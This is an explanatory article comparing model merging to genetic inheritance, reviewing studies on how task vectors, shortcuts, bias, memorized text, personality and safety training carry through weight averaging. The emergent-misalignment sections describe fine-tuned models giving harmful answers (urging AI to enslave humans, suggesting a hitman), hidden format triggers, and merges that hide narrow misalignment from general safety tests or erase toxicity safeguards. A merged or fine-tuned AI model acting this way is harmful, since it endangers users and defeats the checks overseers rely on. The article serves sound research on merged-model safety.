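∇f means the slopes of the output, one for each weight, and the dot means multiplying each weight's change by its slope and adding the results. This *first-order expansion* of the network around the base treats the output as if it changed in a straight line.

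Now average two parents with the task vectors τ₁ and τ₂:

f(x; θ₀ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ½τ₁ · ∇f + ½τ₂ · ∇f ≈ ½f(x; θ₀ + τ₁) + ½f(x; θ₀ + τ₂).

So wherever the expansion is accurate, the merged model's output is the average of its parents' outputs, which is blending inheritance. With N parents, each parent's change to the output is diluted to 1/N of its size.

The expansion ignores the product of the weight changes, which matters in the two-weight network from the first section. Suppose the base has the weights 2 and 2, and the parents have 1 and 3, and 3 and 1. For an input of 1, the slope of the output with respect to each weight is 2, so under the expansion the first parent's changes of −1 and +1 cancel and the output stays at 4. The true output is 3, because the product of the changes is −1. If the changes are a tenth as large, the parents have the weights 1.9 and 2.1 in either order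 and output 3.99. The gap between the merge, which outputs 4, and its parents falls a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01, so blending works better when fine-tuning is short and gentle enough to keep the weight changes small.

Sharing a base also makes merging resemble pooled training. Crisostomi's thesis treats task vectors as approximate gradients. In one step of ordinary gradient descent, each specialist subtracts a small multiple of its own loss gradient from the base weights. Adding all these changes to the base gives the same weights as one step of training on all the tasks together. After that step, the specialists compute their gradients at different weights, so the match is only approximate.

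Blended outputs do not always mean blended traits, though. Suppose a language model scores both refusing a request and answering it, and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the refusal score minus the answering score. A parent with d = 4 refuses 98% of the time and one with d = −1 refuses 27% of the time, so the mid-parent value is 63%. Averaging the scores gives d = 1.5, and the merged model refuses 82% of the time. If all three models always took the higher-scoring option, the first parent and the merged model would always refuse, and the second parent never would. This would look like dominance in Mendel's peas, even though the scores had blended exactly.

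### Where real merges depart from the expansion

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether the expansion explains task arithmetic, as earlier researchers had suggested. They fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image tasks in the usual way, then applied the resulting task vectors to a linearized copy of each model, in which the first-order formula replaces the real network. The copy would have performed like the original if fine-tuning had stayed within the range where the formula approximates the network well, but it was much less accurate on single tasks.

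The same was true of merges of all eight specialists. The last row of the table shows a further experiment, in which the linearized models were fine-tuned directly.

| Model | Average accuracy, smallest CLIP model (%) | Average accuracy, largest CLIP model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no merging | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary merge | 71.4 | 85.1 |
| Same task vectors in the linearized model | 57.1 | 75.2 |
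| Merge of specialists fine-tuned in linearized form | 76.5 | 88.5 |

For the smallest model, the linearized version captured 8.7 of the 23 points that merging added, so most of the gain came from effects that the first-order formula omits. Proportional blending doesn't describe ordinary fine-tuned models well, but developers can train models to come closer to it. As the last row shows, merging worked better in this experiment when the specialists had learned under a strictly linear rule.

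To explain why ordinary merges work anyway, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed *weight disentanglement*. A model has this property if each task vector changes its outputs only on inputs from that vector's own task. For an input x from task t, this means

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Nτ_N) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t),

where the α's are the coefficients of the task vectors. On inputs from none of the tasks, the merged model behaves like the base.

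If a specialist in traffic signs is merged with a specialist in satellite images, then under perfect disentanglement the satellite specialist has no effect on how the merged model reads traffic signs. Its poor accuracy on signs doesn't pull the merged model down toward a mid-parent value. The merged model's accuracy on signs depends only on the coefficient of the traffic-sign vector. At a coefficient of 1, the merged model would keep the full skill. At 1/2, its accuracy depends on how the traffic-sign model responds when the change to its weights is halved, and that response can be strongly nonlinear.

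Real models have the property only in part. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that adding a second task vector rarely changed the model's answers on the first task when both coefficients were small, but did so more often once they rose above 1. This fits Ilharco and colleagues' finding that coefficients of 0.3 to 0.5 usually work well. Larger models had the property to a greater degree, and models with random weights lacked it, so it seems to develop during pretraining.

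These were measurements on particular models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved conditions under which adding task vectors works in a transformer without replacing it by a linear approximation. Their transformer has a single layer, and each task is a yes-or-no question whose answer depends on whether a certain pattern or its opposite appears more often in the input. A number ρ measures how similar the patterns of two tasks are. It is 0 for unrelated tasks and 1 for identical ones. The merged model is

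θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂.

For ρ of 0 or more, the merged model performs both tasks well if λ is at least about 1 − ρ, and not so large that it disturbs the first task. Unrelated tasks thus need a λ of about 1. If ρ is 0.8, about 0.2 is enough, because the first parent has already learned most of what the second task requires. (When ρ is negative, the parents have learned contradictory habits, which raise problems of their own.)

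Li and colleagues checked this on a larger image model that classified digits as odd or even, and they used color to vary how similar the tasks were. For nearly unrelated tasks, the best λ they tried was 1.4, and the merged model scored 91.8% and 88.4%, 3.1 and 5.7 points below the specialists. For similar tasks, the best λ was 0.2, and the scores were 95.6% and 92.5%. Adding a fifth of the second parent's weight change brought the merged model within about 3 points of that parent's accuracy.

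The theorem, however, is about sums. For unrelated tasks, it requires both task vectors at roughly full strength, while an even average of two parents includes each at half strength. Such an average may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The condition on λ gives a level above which the merged model is sure to have the skill. Below that level, how much of the skill it has depends on what the other parent and the base already contribute, so the skill need not grow steadily with a parent's share. A parent's share in a merge is therefore not enough to predict how much of a trait the merged model will have.

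## What happens to traits the parents share, and to traits only one has?

Averaging preserves a weight change that all the parents share and dilutes a change that only one parent has. If behavior changed in proportion to the weights, a shared trait would survive a merge at full strength, and a trait from only one parent would keep a fraction of its strength equal to that parent's share of the average.

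Only traits that one parent has and the other lacks can test blending inheritance. When both parents have the same value on a trait, the average is also that value, and particulate inheritance predicts the same result. For example, two pure tall pea plants have tall offspring under either theory.

### Planted shortcuts

A trait that only one parent has is easiest to follow if the researchers plant it themselves. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and taught each copy a different *shortcut*, a rule that gives the answer without reading the review. They inserted made-up words into some reviews and set the labels to match the shortcut. The label depended on which made-up word appeared for one copy, and on the order of two such words for another. Most training reviews kept their true labels, so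 each copy also learned the real task.

Averaging six copies, each with a different shortcut, gave a model that scored close to chance (50%) on all the shortcuts. It did better than its parents on ordinary reviews. By contrast, a model trained on the pooled data kept most of the shortcuts.

Blending predicts a loss nearly as large as this loss. If one parent scores 100% on its shortcut and the other five guess, the mid-parent value is (100 + 5 × 50)/6, or 58%. Merges of two copies are a better test, because the mid-parent value is then about 75%. Zaman and colleagues moved gradually from one copy's weights to another's and found that both shortcuts were gone around the midpoint, while accuracy on ordinary reviews held up.

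Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, ran a similar experiment on images. They trained a network to sort photographs into 100 categories, then trained two copies of it further on photographs with a small patch in one corner that revealed the category. One copy learned a color code, and the other learned a code of black and white pixels. On photographs with the color patch, the first copy scored 98.6% and the second scored 59.4%. An equal average of the two copies scored 65.0%, below the mid-parent value of 79.0%, so it kept only 14% of the first copy's advantage.

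The advantage first shrank at about the rate expected from proportional blending, then fell much faster. When the second copy had a share of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the merge kept 94%, 79%, 50% and 26% of the advantage, while proportional blending would keep 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. The pixel code collapsed sooner, with only 14% of that advantage left when the other copy had a share of 0.3. Two traits can evidently fade at different rates even when their parent models have equal shares.

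Traits faded more slowly when one parent descended from the other. Hess and colleagues taught the pixel code to the copy that already knew the color code, then averaged the models from before and after this training. The result scored 79.7% on the color patch, close to the mid-parent value of 81.8%. Only one round of training separates these two parents, compared with two for copies trained side by side, and the first-order expansion is more accurate over short distances.

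Shared shortcuts survived in both studies with a small loss. Two image networks that had learned the color code scored 98.5% each, and the model made by averaging them scored 96.7%.

But averaging is sure to preserve a shared behavior only if the parents also produce it in a similar way. Zaman and colleagues merged a copy that had learned the simple one-word rule with a copy that had learned a narrower rule, under which the word counts only if a certain third word is also present. The simple rule gives the right answer wherever the narrower one applies, so both copies were perfect on the narrower rule's test, but accuracy dropped partway between them.

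To see whether shared skills use the same weights, Zaman and colleagues used Fisher information to identify the important weights in two pairs of copies, then measured how much those weights overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.81 and 0.77 for classifying reviews, which both copies in a pair could do, and 0.69 and 0.68 for their different shortcuts. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is modest and comes from only two pairs.

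### Social bias

Zaman and colleagues next studied biases that a model learns from unbalanced data. They trained BERT to classify tweets, using one set in which young authors wrote 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones, and another with the same imbalance between men and women. To measure age bias, they calculated the gap between how often a model assigned each label to young authors and to old authors, then added up the gaps.

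The age-biased model had a gap of 0.185. Merging it with the gender-biased model reduced this gap to 0.063 and the gender gap from 0.122 to 0.047. Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 87.1%.

These figures come from two merges, both with unequal shares. Zaman and colleagues chose the shares after seeing how the bias scores varied with them. In the merge with the low age gap, the age-biased parent had a share of 0.3. If the other parent had no age gap, proportional blending would predict a gap of 0.3 × 0.185 = 0.056, slightly less than the merged model's 0.063. For gender, the biased parent's share was 0.6, so blending would predict a gap of at least 0.073, but the merged model's was smaller. The drop in age bias is therefore about what blending would produce, and only the gender result suggests that merging removed more bias than blending would.

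Training one model on both sets of tweets also reduced the gaps, to 0.099 for age and 0.033 for gender. Each set was balanced on the trait that was unbalanced in the other, so pooling them diluted the imbalance in the data. Pooling didn't help with the shortcuts because the other data contained no counterexamples to them.

*BYOL* (2026) reports newer evidence from larger models, using versions of Gemma 3, a Google language model, specialized in Chichewa and Māori. The specialists did worse than ordinary Gemma 3 on English tests of social bias and toxicity, but the merged models closely matched it. The specialist's share in the Chichewa merge was 0.6, so proportional blending would have moved the merged model's scores more than halfway from ordinary Gemma 3's to the specialist's.

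Specialists inherit most of their base model's abilities, so ordinary Gemma's abilities are among the traits all the parents share. *MergeBench* (2025), a benchmark for merging specialized language models, likewise found that merged models keep the base's general knowledge better than models trained on all the tasks at once. They kept more of it when the task vectors had small coefficients, which leave the merged weights closer to the base.

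### Memorized text

A language model that trains on the same text many times begins to memorize it. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, each on 3,000 news passages that it saw ten times. Of these passages, 1,000 were the same for all three copies, and the other 2,000 were seen by only one copy.

The memorization score compares how well a model predicts a text with how well the original GPT-2 does. It is roughly the model's perplexity on the text divided by the original's, so the original scores 1.00 and lower scores mean more memorization. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own private passages. On the other copies' private passages it scored about 1.49, worse than the original, because so much repetition had damaged its ability to predict news in general. The merged model scored 0.66 on the private passages and 0.24 on the shared ones.

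For one copy's private passages, the mid-parent value is (0.22 + 1.50 + 1.49)/3, or 1.07. The merged model scored 0.66, well below that, so it seems to have kept more than blending predicts, the opposite of what happened to the shortcuts. But merging also repaired some of the damage to general ability, which lowers the score on every passage, memorized or not. On news that none of the models had seen, the merged model's perplexity was 30.6, compared with 35.3 to 35.8 for its parents and 23.5 for the original GPT-2.

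Dividing each model's score by its relative perplexity on unseen news removes this general effect. The logarithm of the result is a fairer measure of memorization. The table shows this measure for merges of two, three and four copies, calculated from Zaman and colleagues' figures.

| Copies merged | Score on private text | Score on shared text | Memorization of private text kept | Kept under exact blending |
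|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 53% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 35% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 27% | 25% |

On this scale, memorization of private text blends almost exactly. For three copies the share kept stays between 35% and 37% whether they made 5, 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data. (The same calculation for BERT gives somewhat less: 47%, 28% and 20% for two, three and four copies.)

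The results probably differ from those for shortcuts because this test reads the model's probabilities directly. A classifier has to choose one label, so a shortcut stops affecting the choice once other evidence in the review outweighs it, even if it still shifts the probabilities.

Zaman and colleagues suggest protecting privacy by splitting the data, training a model on each part, and averaging the models, so that personal details found in only one part fade. Based on the numbers, such details would fade but not disappear, and details repeated across the parts would hardly fade.

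### Does a merged model lie between its parents?

Zaman and colleagues put their expectation into a formula. If Ψ(θ) is the score on some test of a model with weights θ, then

min Ψ(θᵢ) ≤ Ψ(θ_merged) ≤ max Ψ(θᵢ),

where the minimum and maximum are over the parents. This is a looser claim than blending, which picks out one point in the range. It explains why shared traits survive, since parents with nearly equal scores leave the merged model little room to differ. For a private trait the range is wide, and the formula doesn't determine where in it the merged model will be.

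They offer it as a broad rule, but their own results include exceptions. The merge of six copies classified ordinary reviews better than its parents, and the merged GPT-2 predicted unseen news better than any of its parents. Model soups had already done better than their parents on images.

The merged model may score better for the same reason that it loses private traits. Models trained for the same task learn much the same skill, but each makes some mistakes of its own. These mistakes are private traits, so averaging would weaken them while preserving the skill. Zaman and colleagues also propose this explanation.

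### Emergent misalignment

Some traits appear as a side effect of training for something else. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user fed up with her husband hire a hitman. On a set of selected questions, it gave answers like these 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

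This is *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behavior that follows training on a narrow kind of bad behavior. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, rather than insecure code, made as many as 40% of answers misaligned. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and found the effect consistently in only two, both very large.

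A model trained on bad medical advice has a narrow trait, giving bad answers to medical questions, and a broad one, giving bad answers to other questions. A model trained on risky financial advice has a different narrow trait but much the same broad one. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, used this to compare a trait the parents share with a trait only one parent has, in otherwise similar merges.

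Zhou and Rodolà took two adapters for each of two base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. One adapter was trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. They merged these two with each other, and also merged a bad-advice adapter with a benign one trained on an unrelated task. In each merge, they rescaled the second adapter so its weight changes were as large as the first's in each part of the network. Another language model judged the answers, and they counted the misaligned ones as a share of all coherent answers.

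The table shows how much broad misalignment survived merging. With a benign partner, the figures are percentages of the unmerged model's rate. With a misaligned partner, they are percentages of the rate that blending the two parents would give, so exact blending would show as 100% in every row.

| Partner's share | Benign partner, exact blending | Benign partner, Qwen | Benign partner, Llama | Misaligned partner, Qwen | Misaligned partner, Llama |
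|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 62% | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 37% | 19% | 83% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 91% |

Two misaligned parents passed on 83% to 96% of the blended rate at every share, although they had learned from different kinds of bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests why. It found that four unrelated kinds of training data act on the same small set of directions in a model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an unmodified model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. If different kinds of bad advice push a model the same way, the parents'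 changes reinforce each other when averaged. But this evidence is about activations, and Zhou and Rodolà averaged weights.

### Why the private trait collapses

If traits blended exactly, averaging a misaligned model equally with a benign one would leave half of the broad misalignment. Only about 1% was left. In Llama, even a benign share of 0.2 removed more than half of the misalignment.

As in the earlier example of refusals, the scores behind the answers could blend exactly while the rates do not. The rate is again 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is now the score for a misaligned answer. Suppose the misaligned parent gives such answers 40% of the time (d = −0.4) and the benign parent 0.1% of the time (d = −6.9). If the benign parent's share is 0.2, d is −1.7 and the merged model gives misaligned answers 15% of the time, whereas blending the rates would give 32%. If the shares are equal, d is −3.65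 and the rate is 2.5%, whereas blending the rates would give 20%.

The formula is only an illustration, because the real curves fell less than it predicts when the benign parent's share was small and further when the shares were equal. But it shows why a trait can nearly vanish while half of the weight change behind it remains. The two misaligned parents have similar values of d, so averaging them changes d little.

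The partner's share alone doesn't predict how much misalignment is lost, either. Zhou and Rodolà repeated some merges without rescaling the partner. The pattern was much the same when the partner was an adapter trained on mathematics, but when it was one trained for retrieval (finding relevant documents), a share of 0.1 removed all the misalignment, both narrow and broad.

The rule for combining adapters also affected how much misalignment remained. In one comparison at a benign share of 0.1, a plain weighted average kept 85% of Qwen's broad misalignment, while TIES, which discards small and conflicting changes, kept 48%. That comparison used fewer answers than the main experiment, which is why its figure for the plain average differs from the 78% in the table. Differences of a few points between table entries don't mean much.

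### Why the broad trait fades first

The narrow trait survived merging better than the broad one. When the benign partner had a share of 0.4, the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical answers. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two traits in four models at seven shares each. The narrow trait survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and the broad trait did not survive significantly better in any. Most of the other six comparisons were at the ends of the range, where merging had either changed little or removed nearly everything. The narrow trait also survived better with two other benign partners and under stricter or looser definitions of a misaligned answer.

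Averaging shrinks every weight change in an adapter by the same factor, so the difference must come from how the two traits depend on those changes. To test whether the broad trait depends on many tiny changes that merging wipes out, Zhou and Rodolà deleted parts of the adapter's changes without merging it with another. Both traits turned out to depend mostly on the large changes. The Qwen model retained 74% of the broad trait and 86% of the narrow one when they kept only the largest quarter of the changes, but lost both when they kept a random quarter.

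Deleting weight changes at random again weakened the broad trait more. With a random 60% of the changes left, the narrow trait kept about 30% of its strength in Qwen and 20% in Llama, while the broad trait never kept more than about 10%. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that the adapter stores the narrow trait redundantly, so part of the weight change is enough to produce it, and that it stores the broad trait less redundantly.

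Training on medical questions may also push the model further toward bad answers on those questions than on others, which is compatible with their explanation. In the formula above, d would then start higher for the narrow trait, and it would take more dilution to make bad answers rare. Betley and colleagues' results suggest this, since their models misbehaved more when the format of the test questions resembled that of the training data.

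The traits fade in the reverse of the order in which they can develop. Schreiber and Goldstein saved models at intervals during training on insecure code and found that, on average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before broad misalignment appeared. Merging with an unrelated partner shrinks the weight changes from training, which is loosely like returning to an earlier point in it. The two aren't equivalent, because training doesn't move the weights in a straight line. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, another Alibaba model, however, Betley and colleagues found that performance on the coding task kept improving after misalignment had set in. They doubted that stopping training early would prevent the misalignment.

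### Checking a merged model

The order of fading makes merged models harder to test for safety. General questions that would have exposed a suspect model may reveal almost nothing wrong once it is merged with benign ones, while the merged model still gives dangerous medical advice. To find the problem, a tester needs questions from the domain in which the suspect model was trained, and someone who downloaded that model may not know what the domain was.

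Experiments that dilute the training data instead of the weights give another reason for caution. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which made the task resemble the training data. It is not known whether merged models have hidden triggers like this, but a low score on standard questions can't rule them out.

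*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the score depends on the judge, the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned and the choice of questions. It tested eight kinds of misbehavior separately and found that a low overall rate can hide large shifts in some of them. The 1% that remains after an even merge is therefore a result on one particular measure. That measure is fairly sound, since Zhou and Rodolà's judge agreed well with a second language model and with a human on 90% of a small sample.

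Their experiments also cover only adapters, and the misalignment tests used only two families of language models, with eight general questions and eight from each domain. Merging models in which fine-tuning changed every weight might give different results. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The steep loss of traits that only one parent has is better supported in general, because Zaman and colleagues, Hess and colleagues, and Zhou and Rodolà all found it in different kinds of network.

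### A skill that no merge recreated

Blending also implies that a merged model can't be good at a skill that all its parents are weak at. Zhou and Rodolà tested this with *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One parent had learned to classify activations, and the other to answer questions about the hidden instructions given to the model that produced them. A third oracle had trained on both tasks together.

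None of the oracles had practiced the test task, which was to name a word that another model had been trained to keep secret. On Qwen3-8B, neither parent succeeded more than 9.5% of the time, while the jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time. Zhou and Rodolà merged the parents in many proportions and by several methods, and the merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge beat both parents, which blending would rule out, but it had only 53% of the joint oracle's accuracy. On classification, it kept 84% of the joint oracle's advantage over guessing.

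To find out what was missing, the researchers looked for the weighted sum of the two parents' weight changes that came closest to the joint oracle's. It accounted for only 37% of the oracle's changes, measured by the sum of their squares. Letting the proportions vary across the network raised this to 40%. The remainder alone scored 0% on the secret words, but as they gradually added it to the closest sum of the parents, accuracy rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

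This shows that the joint oracle's skill depends on weight changes that no weighted sum of these parents contains. Such a sum could still have the skill, because quite different weights can produce the same behavior, and even two training runs on identical data would end at different weights. The stronger evidence is that every merge they tried fell well short. By contrast, the AppWorld agents whose merge matched a jointly trained agent had practiced the same kind of work. Finding the secret word seems to require something a model learns only by training on both tasks at once.

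## Do personality and safety training come out in between?

Politeness, extraversion and caution come in degrees, unlike finding a secret word, so blending inheritance predicts that merging parents at opposite ends of the scale gives a model in the middle. Experiments on writing style largely support this. The effects of safety training are less predictable. When one group merged a model evenly with its safety-trained version, some effects of the training came out halfway between the two parents, one disappeared, and on some tests the merged model scored higher than both.

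### Ten personalities from one model

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned ten versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 10,000 dialogues. They made one high and one low version for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). To score a model, they asked it the 44 items of a standard personality questionnaire as interview questions, and another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. On extraversion, for example, the original model scored 2.80, the high version 4.48 and the low version 1.95. The difference in weights between a version and the original is a task vector, which they call a *personality vector*.

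Adding one personality vector to the original model at strengths from 0.1 to 2.0 changed the trait smoothly, with a correlation above 0.9 between strength and score. Strengths below 1 gave scores between the original model's and the fine-tuned version's, and strengths above 1 exaggerated the trait. With the vector for low agreeableness, the model wrote at strength 1 that it cared only about people who could help it reach its goals, and at strength 2 it called the reader a pawn.

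A correlation above 0.9 shows that the score rises with the strength, but not that it rises in proportion. In the two-weight network from the first section, half of the weight change gives a quarter of the trait, yet the correlation between strength and trait is 0.97 for strengths from 0 to 1.

Sun and colleagues then added five vectors at once, one per trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. The models became worse at following instructions when the strengths summed to more than 2, so the team kept each strength between 0.1 and 0.4. When every strength is 0.2, they sum to 1 and the merge is an even average of five personalities. The average correlation between strength and score was now 0.58, and only 0.42 for neuroticism. DARE, a method that randomly thins out the weight changes before combining them, raised the average to 0.65. Describing the desired personality in the prompt worked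 better than any of the merges, with a correlation of 0.83.

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to interference, because the ten vectors overlap. Their cosine similarity was above 0.3, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Part of the drop may instead come from the range of strengths, which went up to 2 for single vectors but only 0.4 for combined ones. A narrower range lowers a correlation even without interference, because chance variation in the scores matters more. The questionnaire may also make the method look more effective than it is. When the models described themselves in 300 words, the correlation between strength and word choice was only 0.18, or 0.30 with DARE.

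None of the 32 combinations contains both the high and the low version of a trait, so they don't test the mid-parent value directly. A merge exactly midway between the two agreeableness versions would score 3.0, well below the original model's 4.24. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a merge of opposite Big Five personalities, but two groups have merged models with opposite writing styles.

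### Merging polite with rude

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, trained five pairs of adapters for Meta's Llama-2-7B. The two adapters in each pair were opposites in politeness, sentiment, formality, simplicity or humor. The researchers merged each pair in varying proportions, had the merged models continue 1,000 story prompts, and used a classifier to score the results from 0 to 1.

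For politeness, formality and simplicity, the score rose in a roughly straight line with the share of the high-scoring parent, as blending predicts. For sentiment and humor, the score also rose, but it flattened near both ends.

The formula for refusals in an earlier section would produce such flattening if the scores behind the classifier's probabilities blended exactly. Suppose the probability is 95% for the positive parent and 5% for the negative one. An even merge would then get 50%, the mid-parent value. But a merge with a 0.75 share of the positive parent would get 81%, while blending the probabilities themselves in proportion would give 72.5%.

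Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also compared each merged model with a model fine-tuned on a mixture of the two kinds of text in the same proportions. The two models' scores differed by 0.05 on average, ranging from 0.006 for formality to 0.105 for humor. For these styles, averaging the weights therefore has much the same effect as mixing the training data, and it takes two training runs instead of one for every proportion.

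In merges of adapters for several styles, changing one style usually had little effect on the others. An exception was a mix of the humorous, formal and simple models. Humor and formality scores could be high near each of the parents and lowest in between, apparently because models trained for one of these styles also leaned toward another.

An average politeness score of 0.5 could come from texts that are all moderately polite, or from an even mixture of polite and rude texts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report evidence in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* that a single answer can be intermediate. They trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B to use easy or hard words, then asked for two adjectives that describe a teacher. The easy version's answer averaged 1.60 syllables per word, the hard version's 1.94, and a merged model's 1.76.

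Wang and colleagues did the same for length, sentence complexity, sentiment and politeness, and measured how far each style deviated from a straight line as the shares changed. The normalized squared error averaged 0.007 for merged models and 0.013 for models trained on mixed data. An ensemble of the two parents had an error of 0.022, though much of that came from extrapolating beyond the parents, where ensembling does badly.

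A merge could also affect style and skill differently. When Wang and colleagues merged a model that wrote concise code with one that wrote verbose code, the merged models wrote code of intermediate length. Code of moderate length passed the tests most often, so the merged models performed better than either parent even though their style fell between the two.

### What subtraction removes

Adding a personality vector strengthens a trait, so subtracting it might produce the opposite trait. Sun and colleagues tested this at full strength. The table gives the original model's score on each trait and the scores after adding or subtracting each vector.

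| Trait | Original | High vector added | Low vector added | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the score, but their figures show that it lowered the score for all five traits. Adding the low-trait vectors also lowered the scores. If a trait changed linearly with the weights, adding and subtracting the same vector would have opposite effects.

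The overlap between the vectors may explain this. All ten versions learned to talk like a person with feelings and habits, whichever trait they were learning. If c is this shared change and d is the change specific to the trait, the high vector is roughly c + d and the low vector c − d. Subtracting the low vector adds −c + d, which pushes the trait up but also removes some of the model's ability to talk about itself as a person. The models began to answer with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which are unlikely to earn a high score on any trait. The trait-specific part still had an effect, since subtracting the low vector always left a higher score than subtracting the high one. Song and Zheng describe a similar side effect, where subtracting task vectors to remove bias often makes a model less fluent.

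Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting one opposite from the other. The shared change c cancels, because (c + d) − (c − d) = 2d, which leaves a *style vector* that they can add to other models. When they tried this on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, the style changed on average 58% as much as between the original parents, and length on mathematics problems changed only 38% as much. They attribute this partly to the model starting nearer the middle of each scale, which left less room to move. Combining two style vectors had nearly additive effects, although the main results are for pairs they picked because the styles interfered least.

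Personality vectors transfer to other models too. Adding the vector for high extraversion to a model that plays the role of Beethoven raised its extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9. If the effects on the score had added up, the result would have been 4.9. When asked whether it was sometimes shy, the model talked about a lonely childhood before the merge and replied that it was a genius afterward. The coefficients were 0.6 for the Beethoven model's task vector and 1.4 for the personality vector, so this was a sum rather than an average.

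### Half of the safety training

Companies turn a base model into an assistant by *instruction tuning*, which here means all the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, with each parent's share ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. They mostly used SLERP, which follows an arc between the parents instead of a straight line, but plain averages gave nearly the same results.

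The study measured *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It grouped answers by the probability the model gave them, compared that probability with the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps. A model that is 90% confident and right 40% of the time has an error of 0.5. Instruction tuning greatly increased this error. On a set of difficult science questions, it raised average confidence from around 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

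The table shows the results of an even merge for Gemma-3-12B, a Google language model.

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Mid-parent value | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error on MMLU-Pro (lower is better) | 0.024 | 0.533 | 0.279 | 0.265 |
| Following explicit instructions (%) | 19.4 | 77.1 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Hard competition mathematics (%) | 16.3 | 55.8 | 36.1 | 43.0 |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (%) | 42.4 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 44.1 |
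| Safety on ToxiGen, a test of toxicity (higher is better) | 43.2 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 43.3 |
| Hazardous knowledge (%) | 56.2 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 58.8 |

The merged model's calibration and instruction following were almost exactly a blend of its parents'. Its mathematical skill stayed closer to the better parent's, and its MMLU-Pro accuracy exceeded both parents', much as in a model soup. On ToxiGen, however, it lost the whole benefit of instruction tuning. All these results come from the same weights in the same proportions, so there is no single rule for how much of the safety training a merged model keeps.

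The ToxiGen score fell early. A merge with only a 0.1 share of the base model scored 58.2, losing 65% of the improvement. With a base share of 0.5 or more, the score stayed at 43.2 or 43.3. Scores this flat suggest that the test has hit a floor, so it could miss some remaining effect of the safety training. Qwen2.5-7B is a slight exception to Hu and colleagues' statement that no merged model was less safe than its base. Its base scored 60.3 and its instruction-tuned version 82.8, while all nine merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3.

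Hazardous knowledge, tested with questions relevant to building weapons and similar misuse, hardly changed. Instruction tuning leaves most of this knowledge in place, so both parents have it. In both model families, the equal-weight merge scored slightly higher than either parent, perhaps for the same reason it did better on MMLU-Pro.

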